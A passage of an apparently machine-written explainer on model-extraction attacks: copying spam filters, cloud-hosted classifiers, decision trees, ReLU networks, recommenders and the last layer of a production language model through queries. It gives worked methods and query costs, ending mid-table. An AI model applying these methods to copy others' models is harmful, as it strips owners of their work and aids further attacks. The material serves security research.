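# Stealing a Machine Learning Model by Querying It, with Content Recommenders as the Example

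## What copying a model through its answers means

Model extraction, or model stealing, means building a copy of a machine learning model from its outputs. The original is called the target model, and the copy is called the surrogate model. The person making the copy sends inputs to the target, saves the outputs and trains the surrogate on the pairs, without seeing the target's internals or training data. Researchers have done this to spam filters, image classifiers, language models and recommenders, which are systems that choose the films, products or videos a person sees next.

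A trained model is a function that computes an output from an input x, such as an email or a photograph, and a large set of stored numbers called parameters. Training searches for parameter values that reproduce known examples, such as emails that people have already marked as spam or not. Companies seldom share the parameters. Instead, customers' software sends an input through an interface and receives an output, and each such exchange is called a query. In *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) describe the usual commercial arrangement, in which the customer pays per query and has black-box access, meaning they see only inputs and outputs.

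A query and its answer together make a training example, which is a problem for the model's owner. To train an image classifier, someone has to collect photographs and pay people to label them. A customer who sends an unlabelled photograph to a commercial classifier and gets back "golden retriever, 0.93" now has a labelled photograph. Ten thousand such answers make a training set labelled by the target model instead of by people. The customer doesn't need to exploit a bug, because the service exists to give answers. With the owner's permission, engineers routinely use the same procedure, called distillation, to train a small model on the outputs of a large one. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) notes that many providers forbid customers to do this. The disputes between chatbot companies in 2025 and 2026 are about distillation without permission.

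The attack goes back to *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005), which used membership queries against spam filters. A membership query, an idea from learning theory, submits a chosen item to a classifier and returns only its class. The paper's hypothetical spammer wants the smallest change that gets a message delivered and doesn't need a perfect copy of the filter. Against a linear filter, however, the spammer finds that change by estimating the filter's parameters. Such a filter multiplies each feature of a message by a weight, adds up the results and blocks the message if the total passes a threshold. The spammer starts with one blocked message and one delivered message and changes the first into the second, one feature at a time, until the filter's decision changes. The last feature changed must have a nonzero weight, and a binary search on its value gives a message whose total is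 almost exactly at the threshold. From there, the spammer adjusts each other feature until the decision changes again, and the size of the adjustment gives that feature's weight relative to the weight of the feature used in the binary search. The number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of features.

That works when features vary continuously. When a feature is just the presence or absence of a word, small steps are impossible, and Lowd and Meek proved that even deciding whether a given word can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. They could still guarantee finding a message that would get past the filter with at most twice the minimum number of changes. They tested this on two filters they had trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The median number of queries per attack ranged from 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the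 filter and the word list, and more than half the messages found were within 17% of the minimum number of changes. These figures exclude runs that could not start because no permitted change flipped the verdict, which made up 16.3% of runs against one filter and 27.6% against the other. The spammer needed only partial knowledge of the filter, whereas the 2016 attacks on commercial cloud services tried to copy the whole model.

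### Accurate, faithful or identical

How good a copy is depends on what it is for. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) separate three goals in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*. To see the difference, suppose the target filter classifies eight of ten emails correctly but delivers one piece of spam and blocks one genuine invoice.

A first surrogate classifies all ten emails correctly. Its accuracy, the share of inputs it classifies correctly, is 10/10, but its fidelity, the share on which it gives the target's output, is only 8/10. A second surrogate gives the target's output every time, including delivering the spam and blocking the invoice, so its fidelity is 10/10 and its accuracy is 8/10. A third is functionally equivalent to the target, which means it gives the same output on these ten emails and on every other possible input, even random strings nobody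 would send. The second and third surrogates give identical outputs on the ten emails, and more testing can only reduce the uncertainty about whether a surrogate is functionally equivalent. Jagielski and colleagues show that deciding whether two neural networks are functionally equivalent is NP-hard in general, even when their parameters are known.

In symbols, with f for the target, g for the surrogate and y for the correct answer, over N test inputs:

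- accuracy = (number of inputs where g(x) = y) / N
- fidelity = (number of inputs where g(x) = f(x)) / N
- functional equivalence: g(x) = f(x) for every x in the input space

Requiring identical parameters would be stricter still, but queries cannot show that a copy of a common kind of neural network meets this standard, because many different sets of parameters compute the same function. For example, many networks use the ReLU function, which passes positive values through and turns negative ones into zero. Doubling the weights and bias going into a ReLU unit and halving the weights going out leaves the network's outputs unchanged.

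A rival who wants a working product needs accuracy, and a surrogate that outperforms the target is welcome. Jagielski and colleagues call this aim theft. Fidelity matters more to an attacker whose aim is reconnaissance, which means studying the copy in order to attack the original. This attacker may look for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause a wrong output. Examples that work on the surrogate are useful only if they also work on the target.

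Fidelity is also harder to get by training. Jagielski and colleagues trained surrogates on a target's answers for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, varying only the random starting parameters and the random order of the examples. The surrogates agreed with the target on about 93% of test images. Matching the target's starting parameters and example order raised this only to 93.7%. On uniformly random inputs, agreement was about 60%. The same researchers reached 97.6% on photographs of house numbers, so 93% is not a general ceiling. Agreement does generally seem to depend heavily on the test inputs, so a fidelity figure means little without knowing which inputs were used.

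### What the attacker has to start with

*I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) sorts what an attacker knows by whether it concerns the model's training data, outputs or architecture.

The attacker's data may matter most. At best, the attacker has examples from the same source as the target's training set. Otherwise, they may have data from the same field, unrelated data, or no data, in which case they have to invent their queries (a data-free attack). Jagielski and colleagues report that, on the house-number photographs, a surrogate trained on 250 answers from the target reached 79.3% accuracy. When the attacker could also use the rest of the training images, without labels, the same 250 answers gave 95.8%, compared with 97.4% for the target.

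The outputs range from a bare label, through a label with a confidence score, to scores for every class. Scores for every class give an attacker the most information, but the practical gain can be small. Jagielski and colleagues found that the five highest probabilities trained a surrogate about as well as all 1,000. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports an experiment with a medical image classifier and mostly unrelated query images, in which training on probabilities gave 37.06% accuracy and training on labels alone gave 40.15%. Labels cannot contain more information than the probabilities they come from, so the training method probably made poor use of the probabilities.

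A model's architecture is the number and kind of layers it has and how they connect. An attacker who knows the architecture can train a surrogate with the same one, and an attacker who wants to recover the exact parameters has to know it or work it out. It matters less for copying the model's behaviour. In *Black-Box Attacks on Sequential Recommenders via Data-Free Model Extraction*, Yue, He and colleagues (2021) tried three surrogate architectures against three target architectures, and one surrogate architecture gave the closest copies on average across all the targets.

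The query budget is the number of queries the attacker can make. Oliynyk and colleagues point out that papers often report this upper limit as the number an attack needs, although the surrogate may have stopped improving long before the attacker reaches it. They also warn against comparing results from attackers with different starting positions. They sorted 47 papers on copying image classifiers into 24 combinations of attacker knowledge and found no studies for a quarter of the combinations.

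### How a recommender makes its list

A recommender ranks a catalogue's items for each user. In a common design, each user and each item has a vector, a short list of numbers that training adjusts until users' vectors line up with those of the items they chose. An item's score for a user is the inner product of their two vectors, which is found by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. If a user's vector is (2, 1) and three films have the vectors A = (1.5, 0), B = (1, 2) and C = (0, 1), the films score 3, 4 and 1, so the order is B, A, C. A real system scores thousands or millions of items and shows the k items with the highest scores, called the top-k list, usually without the scores.

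A ranked list reveals much less without its scores. Suppose an attacker knew the film vectors and wanted the user's, (u, v). The scores of A and B would give two equations, 1.5u = 3 and u + 2v = 4, so u = 2 and v = 1. The order B, A, C gives only inequalities, which hold for any positive u as long as v lies between 0.25u and 1.5u. The users (2, 2.9) and (2, 1) therefore get the same list, although film C nearly ties with A for the first user and is far behind it for the second. For items below place k, the attacker learns only that they scored lower than those on the list.

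*Green-Red Watermarking for Recommender Systems* (2026) calls the restriction to top-k lists an information bottleneck. *A Cognitive Distribution and Behavior-Consistent Framework for Black-Box Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2026) similarly says that order alone, without the distances between items, is a sparse signal to train on. Still, a ranked list contains much more information than a label. A list of 100 items gives the order of 99 adjacent pairs and shows that all 100 items rank above the rest of the catalogue.

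Most of the attacks on recommenders in later sections concern sequential recommenders, which predict a person's next item from the ordered list of earlier ones. They need no stored vector for each user, because they compute one from the history. Three designs recur:

- NARM, from Li, Ren and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Attentive Session-based Recommendation*, reads the clicks one after another with a recurrent network and uses attention, a learned weighting, to emphasise those that best reveal what the person is after.
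- SASRec, from Kang and McAuley (2018), in *Self-Attentive Sequential Recommendation*, drops the recurrent network and uses attention alone to weigh all the earlier items together.
- BERT4Rec, from Sun, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *BERT4Rec*, applies attention in both directions along the history and learns by filling in items that the training procedure has hidden.

A recommender takes a user's click history as input, so anyone who can click can write an input. *LLM4MEA* (Zhao, Jing and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who can only click, sees every item and its title, and gets back a top-k list without probabilities. An ordinary visitor is in roughly the same position. People on a shopping or video site query the model whenever they click something and a new list appears, so the owner cannot close that interface without closing the product.

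It also makes queries awkward to count. Yue and colleagues count a whole click history as one unit of budget, but they collect a new list after each click, so a history of 50 clicks can supply about 50 lists.

Recommenders are harder to copy than image classifiers in one respect, because the attacker can rarely use public data. A photograph from any collection is a valid input to an image classifier, but a viewing history from one film service is not a valid input to a recommender with a different catalogue, so the attacker usually has to get real histories from the platform or make them up.

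### Agreement@K and Recall@10

Fidelity and accuracy both need a version for ranked lists. Yue and colleagues define Agreement@K as the number of items that the target's top K and the surrogate's top K have in common, divided by K. Here are two invented lists for one person:

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
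| Surrogate | B | A | D | C | K | F | L | E | M | G |

Seven items, A to G, appear in both top-ten lists, so Agreement@10 is 7/10, or 0.7. The order of items within each list doesn't affect this score. Agreement@1 compares only the first item in each list. These are A and B, which differ, so Agreement@1 is 0.

Recall@10 measures whether a list of ten recommendations contains the next item the person chose. If they next watched film H, which is only on the target's list, the target scores 1 and the surrogate scores 0. If they watched K, which is only on the surrogate's list, the scores are reversed. Researchers average these scores over many people, so if the lists contain the next item for 820 out of 1,000 people, Recall@10 is 0.82. A surrogate can therefore match the target's Recall@10 exactly while three of every ten items it recommends are different from the target's.

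A published Recall@10 figure depends on which items the true next item was ranked against. Kang and McAuley ranked it against 100 randomly chosen items to save computation, and Yue and colleagues did the same. *Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems* (2023) objects to this practice because real recommenders rank the whole catalogue. The difference is large. An item that a model ranks 500th out of 10,000 would never appear in a real top ten. But on average only about five of 100 randomly chosen items would outrank it, so it would make the top ten about 97% of the time.

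Kang and McAuley's own results show how easy it is to score well on the sampled test. On data from the games shop Steam, SASRec had a Recall@10 of 0.87, and a baseline that ranked games by popularity, in the same order for everyone, had 0.72. A surrogate that had learned only which games are popular could therefore score well too, which is a good reason to check its Agreement@10 as well.

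## Recovering simple models exactly: Amazon and BigML, 2016

In 2016, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and a smaller company, BigML, ran cloud services that trained a model on a customer's table of data and then answered queries about new rows. The services returned the scores behind their predictions, often to many decimal places, whereas a recommender usually shows its list without scores. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) showed that a modest number of these answers is enough to reconstruct a simple model exactly. The paper won a Test of Time Award in August 2026, according to the University of Toronto's *Thomas Ristenpart receives USENIX Security Test of Time Award*.

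### Solving for the weights

The easiest target is logistic regression, a common model for sorting inputs into two classes. Like Lowd and Meek's linear spam filter, it starts from a weighted sum of the features. It then adds a constant, b, and converts the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here x is the list of features, w is the list of weights, and w·x is their inner product. Rearranging, with natural logarithms, gives

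log(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + b

The attacker chose x and the service returned p, so the only unknowns are the weights and b, and the equation is linear in them. A model with d features has d + 1 unknowns, so finding them takes d + 1 queries, provided that no equation can be derived from the others.

Suppose the target has the weights 2 and −1 and the constant 0.5, and the attacker sends three queries:

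| Query | Returned p | log(p / (1 − p)) | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.6225 | 0.5 | b = 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.9241 | 2.5 | w₁ + b = 2.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.3775 | −0.5 | w₂ + b = −0.5 |

The first row gives b, and subtracting b from the other two gives w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −1. The attacker can now work out that the target would return 0.8176 for (1, 1) without paying for that query.

The number of queries doesn't depend on how much data the owner used for training. No query depends on an earlier answer either, so the attacker can send them all in one batch. Tramèr and colleagues tested the attack on their own computers, using models trained on public data. It took 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The copies chose the same class as the target on every test input, and their probabilities differed from the target's by less than one part in a billion. At Google's minimum price of $0.50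 per 1,000 predictions, the largest of these attacks would have cost about six cents.

With c classes instead of two, the model has a set of weights and a constant for each class, which makes c(d + 1) parameters. A model that sorted census records with 105 features into five classes had 530. The researchers adjusted a surrogate's parameters until its probabilities matched the returned ones, rather than solving the equations directly, because the formula for each probability involves all the classes. With 265 queries the surrogate agreed with the target on 99.96% of test records, and with 530 it agreed on all of them. For the most common version of this model, 106 sufficiently precise answers would in principle be enough, because the logarithm of the ratio between two class probabilities is again linear in the unknowns.

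Small neural networks are harder to recover exactly, because fitting one can end at a good but inexact solution. More queries make this less likely to matter. The researchers put a layer of 20 units between the census features and the five outputs, which raised the number of parameters to 2,225. The copy agreed with the original on 98.17% of test records after 1,112 queries and 99.96% after 11,125, or five queries per parameter. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) cites the extraction with about a thousand queries as an example of overstated success, and argues that such results mostly reflect the data an attacker already has. That objection seems weaker here than elsewhere, because the attack used invented inputs and full probabilities. But a network with 20 hidden units is very small, and exact recovery of deeper networks takes other methods.

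Knowing what kind of model the target is also helps. When the researchers copied the 530-parameter model with a neural network of 1,000 hidden units, 5,300 queries gave only 99.5% agreement. An attacker who doesn't know the type can collect one set of answers, fit several kinds of model to it and keep the one that best matches the target on further queries.

### Finding the branches of a tree

A decision tree applies a series of tests to an input, such as whether a loan exceeds a certain amount. Each result leads to another test or to a leaf, which holds the output. The tree has no weights to solve for, and a small change to a feature usually has no effect, because the input reaches a different leaf only when the feature crosses a threshold.

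Tramèr and colleagues' path-finding attack depends on telling the tree's leaves apart. BigML calculated confidence scores separately for each part of the tree, so the class and the score together often identified a leaf. Suppose a tree uses an object's size, from 0 to 100, and its colour. The attacker starts with a red object of size 50 and notes the answer. Sizes 0 and 100 give different answers from size 50, so a threshold lies on each side, and a binary search finds them at 40 and 60. The first leaf covers sizes above 40 and up to 60. Next, the attacker keeps the size at 50 and tries every other colour. Each new answer means a new leaf, and the attacker repeats the procedure from there until no new leaves turn up.

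Locating one threshold between 0 and 100 to within 0.001 takes about 17 queries, because each query halves the interval. For a tree with m leaves, the total grows no faster than

m × (d_cat × k + d_num × m × log₂(R / ε))

where d_cat is the number of categorical features, each with k possible values, and d_num is the number of numeric features, each with range R and searched to precision ε.

BigML also accepted queries with features left out, which let an attacker extract a tree with far fewer queries. When the tree reached a test on a missing feature, it stopped and returned the output stored at that point, along with the feature's name. An attacker could send an empty query to learn which feature the tree tested first, then fill in features one at a time to work down the tree. On a tree with 318 leaves that predicted a US state from tax records, this cut the number of queries from 101,057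 to 29,609.

The researchers downloaded eight trees that BigML's users had made public and simulated the attack on them. With incomplete queries, five of the eight copies matched their targets on every input tested, and the other three matched on at least 99.6% of inputs. The errors came from leaves with the same class and score, because a search can miss the threshold between two such leaves.

### The attacks on the live services

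The researchers then attacked models on the real services. They had trained these models in their own accounts, so they did not copy anyone else's.

| Service and model | Data | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, logistic regression | Circles (synthetic points) | 278 | 28 seconds |
| Amazon, logistic regression | Iris (flower measurements) | 644 | 68 seconds |
| Amazon, logistic regression | Digits (handwritten numerals) | 650 | 70 seconds |
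| Amazon, logistic regression | Adult (census income) | 1,485 | 149 seconds |
| BigML, decision tree | German Credit (loan risk) | 1,150 | 631 seconds |
| BigML, decision tree | Steak Survey (how people like their steak) | 4,013 | 2,088 seconds |

All six copies agreed with their targets on 100% of the inputs tested. Amazon charged $0.0001 per prediction, so the most expensive copy of an Amazon model cost 15 cents. Waiting for the services to respond took most of the time.

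The Digits figure matches the formula, since ten classes and 64 features give 10 × 65 = 650 parameters. For Circles, which has only two features and two classes, the formula gives three queries, but the attack took 278. By default, Amazon sorted each numeric feature into bins and gave each bin its own weight, so the attackers first had to find the bin edges by searching for values at which the output jumped. Because each bin held an equal share of the training data, the edges also showed how the owner's private data was distributed.

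A copied model can also help an attacker reconstruct people's faces. Tramèr and colleagues considered an existing attack that reconstructs recognisable faces from a model's outputs, using a model that recognised 40 people. Reconstructing all 40 faces by querying the original model would have taken about 800,000 queries. Copying the model took 41,216 queries, and the researchers could then reconstruct the faces on their own machine.

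*Hype or Reality?* (atakancetinsoy, 2016), a post on BigML's blog, replied that the research posed no threat to the company's platform. It argued that owners could already download their own models and that no customer was charging others for predictions. It added that an owner who did charge could make copying too expensive by raising the price per prediction, and that BigML could detect and slow down systematic querying. The first two points are fair, so the attack on BigML demonstrated only a possible loss. The pricing argument is weaker, because a higher price makes honest use more expensive in the same proportion. A customer who wants more than 1,150 predictions from the German Credit tree still saves money by copying it. The higher price would only deter a customer who could get a similar model more cheaply elsewhere.

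### Rounding or hiding the scores

Since the attacks rely on precise scores, a service could round them. If the three answers in the worked example are rounded to two decimals, they become 0.62, 0.92 and 0.38, and the same calculation gives weights of 1.95 and −0.98 and a constant of 0.49. These are a few per cent off, but the boundary between the two classes hardly moves, so the copy still assigns almost every input to the same class as the original model. Rounding causes larger errors when probabilities are close to 0 or 1. For example, 0.9959 becomes 1.00, and the logarithm in the calculation then has no finite value.

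In their experiments, Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding scores to four or five decimals made no difference to the attack on logistic regression with several classes, and BigML already rounded to five. Rounding to two or three decimals weakened the attack, but it remained far better than one using labels alone. Rounding protected some trees better because it gave more leaves the same score. The attack still worked on two of the classification trees when scores were rounded to three decimals, but rounding to three or four decimals severely undermined it on the others. Rounding did not affect the attack on trees that predict a number, such as a price, because the prediction itself identified the leaf.

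A service can also return only the class. For two-class models, this brings the attacker back to Lowd and Meek's method of searching for the boundary, which took about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as solving equations. The researchers also tried adaptive retraining, in which the attacker trains a rough surrogate, queries the inputs it is least certain about, and retrains it on the answers. The averages below are for their own test models, with agreement measured on test data:

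| Target | With probabilities | With labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two classes | 41 queries, 100% | 827 queries, over 99% |
| Logistic regression, several classes | 260 queries, 100% | 26,000 queries, over 99.9% |
| Neural network, 20 hidden units | 5,410 queries, over 99.9% | 108,200 queries, 99.16% |

Even after a hundredfold increase, the attacks were still cheap because the starting figures were so small. The largest label-only attack on logistic regression used 65,000 queries, which would have cost $6.50 at Amazon's price.

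*Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2018) reduced the number of queries further. Using labels alone, it recovered a two-class linear model with 64 features to within an error of 0.0001 in 900 queries. That is about 14 queries per weight, close to what binary search would need, since halving an interval 14 times shrinks it by a factor of more than 10,000. The paper also tested a service that deliberately gives the wrong label at random. With 40% of the answers wrong, a suitable algorithm could still recover the model, using 36,546 queries at a cost of $3.65, because random errors average out.

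Decision trees are harder to copy from labels alone. Chandrasekaran and colleagues used 244,188 queries on a census-income tree, compared with 18,323 for path-finding, and did not recover trees exactly. On the steak survey, their copy was right 73.1% of the time and the target only 52.1%, so they must have disagreed on at least a fifth of the test cases. *TrEEStealer* (2026) lists only three studies of copying decision trees through queries, so label-only methods that need fewer queries may well exist.

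### The same services since 2016

These results describe the services as they were in 2016. *Stealing Hyperparameters in Machine Learning* (2018) used equation solving on Amazon's service again, to reduce the cost of training. The customer had the service train a model on 3% of the data, recovered its parameters with 200 queries, and used them to work out a hidden training setting. Training on all the data with that setting gave a model for $0.16 instead of $1.02, with accuracy within 1% of the full-price model's. Amazon has since closed the service to new users, and AWS's *What is Amazon Machine Learning?* directs them to a successor, SageMaker AI.

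*Model Extraction Attacks Revisited* (Liang, Li and Pang, 2023) studied newer services from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and the Chinese company Face++ that recognise emotions in faces or sentiment in text. These services run much larger models, whose design the attacker doesn't know. The copies agreed with their targets on about 63% to 85% of test inputs. With about 12,000 queries from the same set of face photographs, agreement was 84% for Microsoft and 64% for Amazon. Coarser scores weakened the attacks but didn't stop them. Copying a commercial model approximately was still practical in 2023, but the study reports no exact recovery like that of 2016.

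Trees have become easier to recover exactly where a service explains its decisions. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) uses counterfactual explanations, which give the smallest change that would have altered the outcome, such as the extra income that would have got a loan approved. Each explanation locates a threshold, so the attacker doesn't need a binary search. The attacker splits the input space at that threshold and queries each part again, until each part has only one outcome. On single trees, this took orders of magnitude fewer queries than path-finding. The method also recovered random forests, which combine the votes of many trees and which BigML had recommended in 2016 as harder to copy. However, the forest experiments used one dataset with five features, and the method needs a service that always finds the smallest change within any region the attacker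 specifies.

For simple models, an attacker can calculate in advance how many queries are enough. Copying a two-class logistic regression with 10,000 features takes 10,001 queries if the service returns precise probabilities, which would have cost $1 at Amazon in 2016. If the service returns only labels, the attack takes 14 queries per weight, or about 140,000 queries, which would have cost $14. Both figures assume that the attacker knows the type of model and how the service encodes its inputs. There was no such formula for the larger models that Liang and colleagues studied, so they had to run their queries first and then measure how closely the copy matched the original.

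## Recovering neural networks: small networks and one layer of a commercial language model

With logistic regression, each precise answer gave the attacker one linear equation, because the output depended on a single weighted sum. A neural network computes many weighted sums in successive layers, with a nonlinear step between layers, so no single set of linear equations describes it. But many networks use ReLU units, which make the network linear within small regions of its input space. Since 2020, cryptographers have used this to recover the parameters of small networks almost exactly. Their methods don't work on commercial language models, but in 2024 researchers found another way to recover one layer of those models.

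### Finding where the slope changes

A ReLU unit adds a constant, the bias, to a weighted sum of its inputs. It outputs the total if that is positive and zero otherwise. As long as no unit's total crosses zero, the active units pass on their totals and the others contribute nothing, so one linear formula describes the whole network. When a unit's total crosses zero, the unit switches on or off and a different linear formula applies. The output doesn't jump, but its slope changes. The network is therefore piecewise linear, and a graph of its output along any straight line through the input space consists of straight segments joined at bends.

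Here is an invented network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output:

- A = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 4)
- B = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 10)
- output = 3A + B

The attacker keeps x₂ at 0 and varies x₁. At x₁ = 0 the output is 10, and a second query a tiny distance away gives a slope of 1. At x₁ = 10 the output is 38 and the slope is 4. The slopes differ, so at least one unit switched somewhere in between. If only one did, the bend is where the two lines meet. Solving 10 + x₁ = 4x₁ − 2 gives x₁ = 4, where both lines predict an output of 14. A query at that point returns 14, so the attacker accepts the point as a single bend. If it returned anything else, the attacker would split the interval and search each half.

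Next, the attacker measures how much the slope changes at (4, 0) in each input direction. Along x₁ it goes from 1 to 4, a change of 3. Along x₂ it goes from −1 to 5, a change of 6. Unit B contributes the same slope on both sides of the bend, so it cancels out, as would any number of other units. Each change therefore equals A's weight for that input multiplied by 3, the weight that connects A to the output. Since 6 is twice 3, A's second weight is twice its first. A's total is zero at (4, 0), so its bias must be −4 times its first weight. The attacker now has A's weights and bias, (1, 2, −4), up to a common multiplier. A positive multiplier makes no difference, because the outgoing weight can be adjusted to compensate.

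The sign of the multiplier does matter. A unit with the values (−1, −2, 4) would switch off where A switches on, and it would bend the graph by the same amount. To tell the two apart, the attacker finds B's weights from B's own bend and then moves from (4, 0) in a direction that changes A's total but not B's. The input (5, 1) returns 23, while (3, −1) returns 14, the same as (4, 0). So A is inactive on the (3, −1) side, which fits (1, 2, −4) and rules out the opposite sign. This test needs at least as many input dimensions as hidden units, because otherwise the attacker may not be able to change one total while keeping the others fixed.

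Once the attacker has the first layer, they can calculate its outputs for any input and start on the second layer in the same way.

### From one hidden layer to eight

In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) turned this idea into an attack on networks with up to three hidden layers. They compared the attack to codebreaking. Like a neural network, a block cipher alternates linear and nonlinear steps, and analysts look for its secret key by comparing the outputs for pairs of slightly different inputs.

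Extra layers make recovery harder. A bend can come from a unit in any layer. To find the first-layer units, the attacker calculates weights from many bends and keeps the results that recur, because two bends from the same first-layer unit give the same weights, while bends from deeper units give inconsistent ones. In the later layers, about half the incoming units are inactive at any bend, so each bend reveals only some of a unit's weights and the attacker must combine results from several bends. Errors also grow with depth. An error of about one in a million in the first layer became one in ten thousand in the second, which could prevent recovery of the third, so the researchers refined each layer's weights before moving to the next.

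The table shows four of their results. A query is one input sent to the network. The last column gives an upper limit on how much the copy's output can differ from the target's for any input in the tested range.

| Inputs, hidden units, outputs | Parameters | Queries | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784–32–1 | 25,120 | 602,000 | 6 in a billion |
| 784–128–1 | 100,480 | 2,970,000 | 4 in 100 million |
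| 80–40–20–1 | 4,020 | 371,000 | 7 in 10 trillion |
| 40–20–10–10–1 | 1,110 | 228,000 | 9 in 100 million |

The network with 100,480 parameters recognised handwritten digits. Copying it took less than an hour and about 30 queries per parameter, compared with one per parameter for logistic regression. The queries would have cost about $300 at Amazon's 2016 price. An earlier attack by Jagielski and colleagues used 1.2 million queries on a network of the same size, but the copy's output could differ from the original's by as much as 34.

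The attack could not handle wide layers beyond the first. In those layers, the attacker usually cannot change one unit's total while keeping the others fixed, so the researchers had to try every combination of signs. There are about a million combinations for 20 units but 2²⁵⁶ for 256 units, which is too many for any computer to try.

Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, found the signs one unit at a time. They made a small change to the input that affected one unit's total much more than the others'. The change passes through that unit to the output only if the unit is active. Other units add noise, so the researchers compared the two sides of 200 bends per unit to see which side usually had the larger effect. On a network with eight hidden layers of 256 units and about 1.25 million parameters, finding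 all the signs took about half an hour on a 256-core computer.

That experiment covered only the signs and assumed that the attacker already had the rest of each weight. The 2020 method was supposed to supply the rest, but *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) points out that in practice it had barely got past the third layer. In deep layers, the equations often don't contain enough independent information to determine every weight, and the attack can mistake bends from later layers for bends from the layer it is working on. After fixing both problems, Liu and colleagues ran the whole attack on networks with eight hidden layers, using only queries. They recovered almost all the weights, and the copies' relative error was at most 0.036% on 73% of the input space. But each of those layers had eight units, compared with 256 in the million-parameter network, so the earlier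 result is weak evidence of what a complete attack can do.

### Recovering a network from labels alone

All these attacks use the network's raw numerical output. If a service returns only a label, such as "dog", the label is usually the same on both sides of a bend, so the attacker cannot see the slope change. The attacker can still find the decision boundary, where the label changes from one class to another. Lowd and Meek's spammer searched for this kind of boundary in a linear filter. In a ReLU network, the boundary is flat within each region and usually changes direction where a unit switches on or off.

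Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, therefore follow the boundary until it changes direction. At each such point, some unit's total is zero, and the points belonging to the same unit together give its weights. They tested the method on a network with 935,370 parameters and four hidden layers, which classified small photographs with 52% accuracy. They recovered its weights, usually to at least 18 bits of precision, or about one part in 260,000. The computation took about 16 hours for the weights and 8.5 hours for the signs on a 256-core machine.

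When attacking each new layer, the researchers assumed a perfect copy of all earlier layers, and they calculated the boundary's direction from the model's internals instead of measuring it with queries. The reported time also leaves out sorting the points by unit, which would have taken weeks with their simple method. The figures therefore don't show that an outsider could have copied the network in a day.

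A unit that is always active is also a problem because it never switches and so never bends the boundary. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, found that some units in trained networks almost never switch, and that the number of queries needed to observe one switching can grow exponentially with depth. Ignoring such a unit introduces errors that stop the attack, so they work out its weights from bends caused by units in the next layer.

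*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, September 2026) presented the first complete label-only attack on trained deep networks. The attack finds the signs by reusing points that the attacker has already collected, so that step needs no further queries. The target networks classified images of handwritten digits or clothing and had four or six hidden layers of 16 units each. The attack recovered every unit except those that were never or almost never active, and the copies gave the same label as their targets on over 98% of 100,000 random-noise inputs. Agreement on real images could be different.

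Recovering the networks with four hidden layers took about 5.3 billion queries, and recovering those with six took about 106 billion, although each network had only about 14,000 parameters. At Amazon's 2016 price, those queries would cost $530,000 and $10.6 million. This makes no economic sense for an attacker who wants a working classifier, because a laptop can train networks of this size in minutes. Still, the result shows that hiding the scores doesn't make recovery impossible, even for networks several layers deep.

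### What exact recovery requires

Most of these attacks assume that the network uses ReLU and consists of fully connected layers, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. They also assume that the attacker knows how many layers and units the network has and can submit any list of numbers as an input, and that the network calculates with high precision, typically 64 bits per number.

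Commercial models rarely meet all these conditions. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) rules out the attacks for its own targets, larger image networks that calculate with 16-bit numbers. Researchers have begun to relax some of the conditions. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) deals with convolutional networks (a common design for images) whose architecture the attacker doesn't know. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (2026) attacks layers that use GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU without its sharp bend.

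The GELU attack also shows why rounding the output may not be a reliable defence. The attacker estimates curvature by comparing the outputs for nearby inputs, and rounding to four decimal places hides the small differences between those outputs. In a test on one target, the score for how well the recovered weights matched the true ones was 0.33. It rose to 0.92 when the attacker used inputs that were further apart, because the differences in output were large compared with the rounding error.

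### The last layer of a language model

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so an attacker can't change an input by a tiny amount. It also contains components that the attacks on small networks can't handle, and it is far larger than any network those attacks have recovered. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) therefore starts at the output and recovers the last layer.

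To predict the next token, a language model turns the text so far into a list of h numbers, the hidden vector. The last layer is a matrix W with one row of h numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The inner product of a token's row and the hidden vector is that token's score, or logit, and the model converts the scores into probabilities. A recommender that ranks items by inner products computes its scores the same way, with a user vector in place of the hidden vector and item vectors in place of the rows of W.

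The vocabulary is much larger than h. In the smallest version of Meta's LLaMA, for example, h is 4,096 and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. Each answer is a list of 32,000 scores that all depend on the same 4,096 numbers.

A small example shows what this reveals. Suppose there are four tokens and W has the rows (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1). Three prompts produce these hidden vectors and scores:

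| Hidden vector | Scores for the four tokens |
|---|---|
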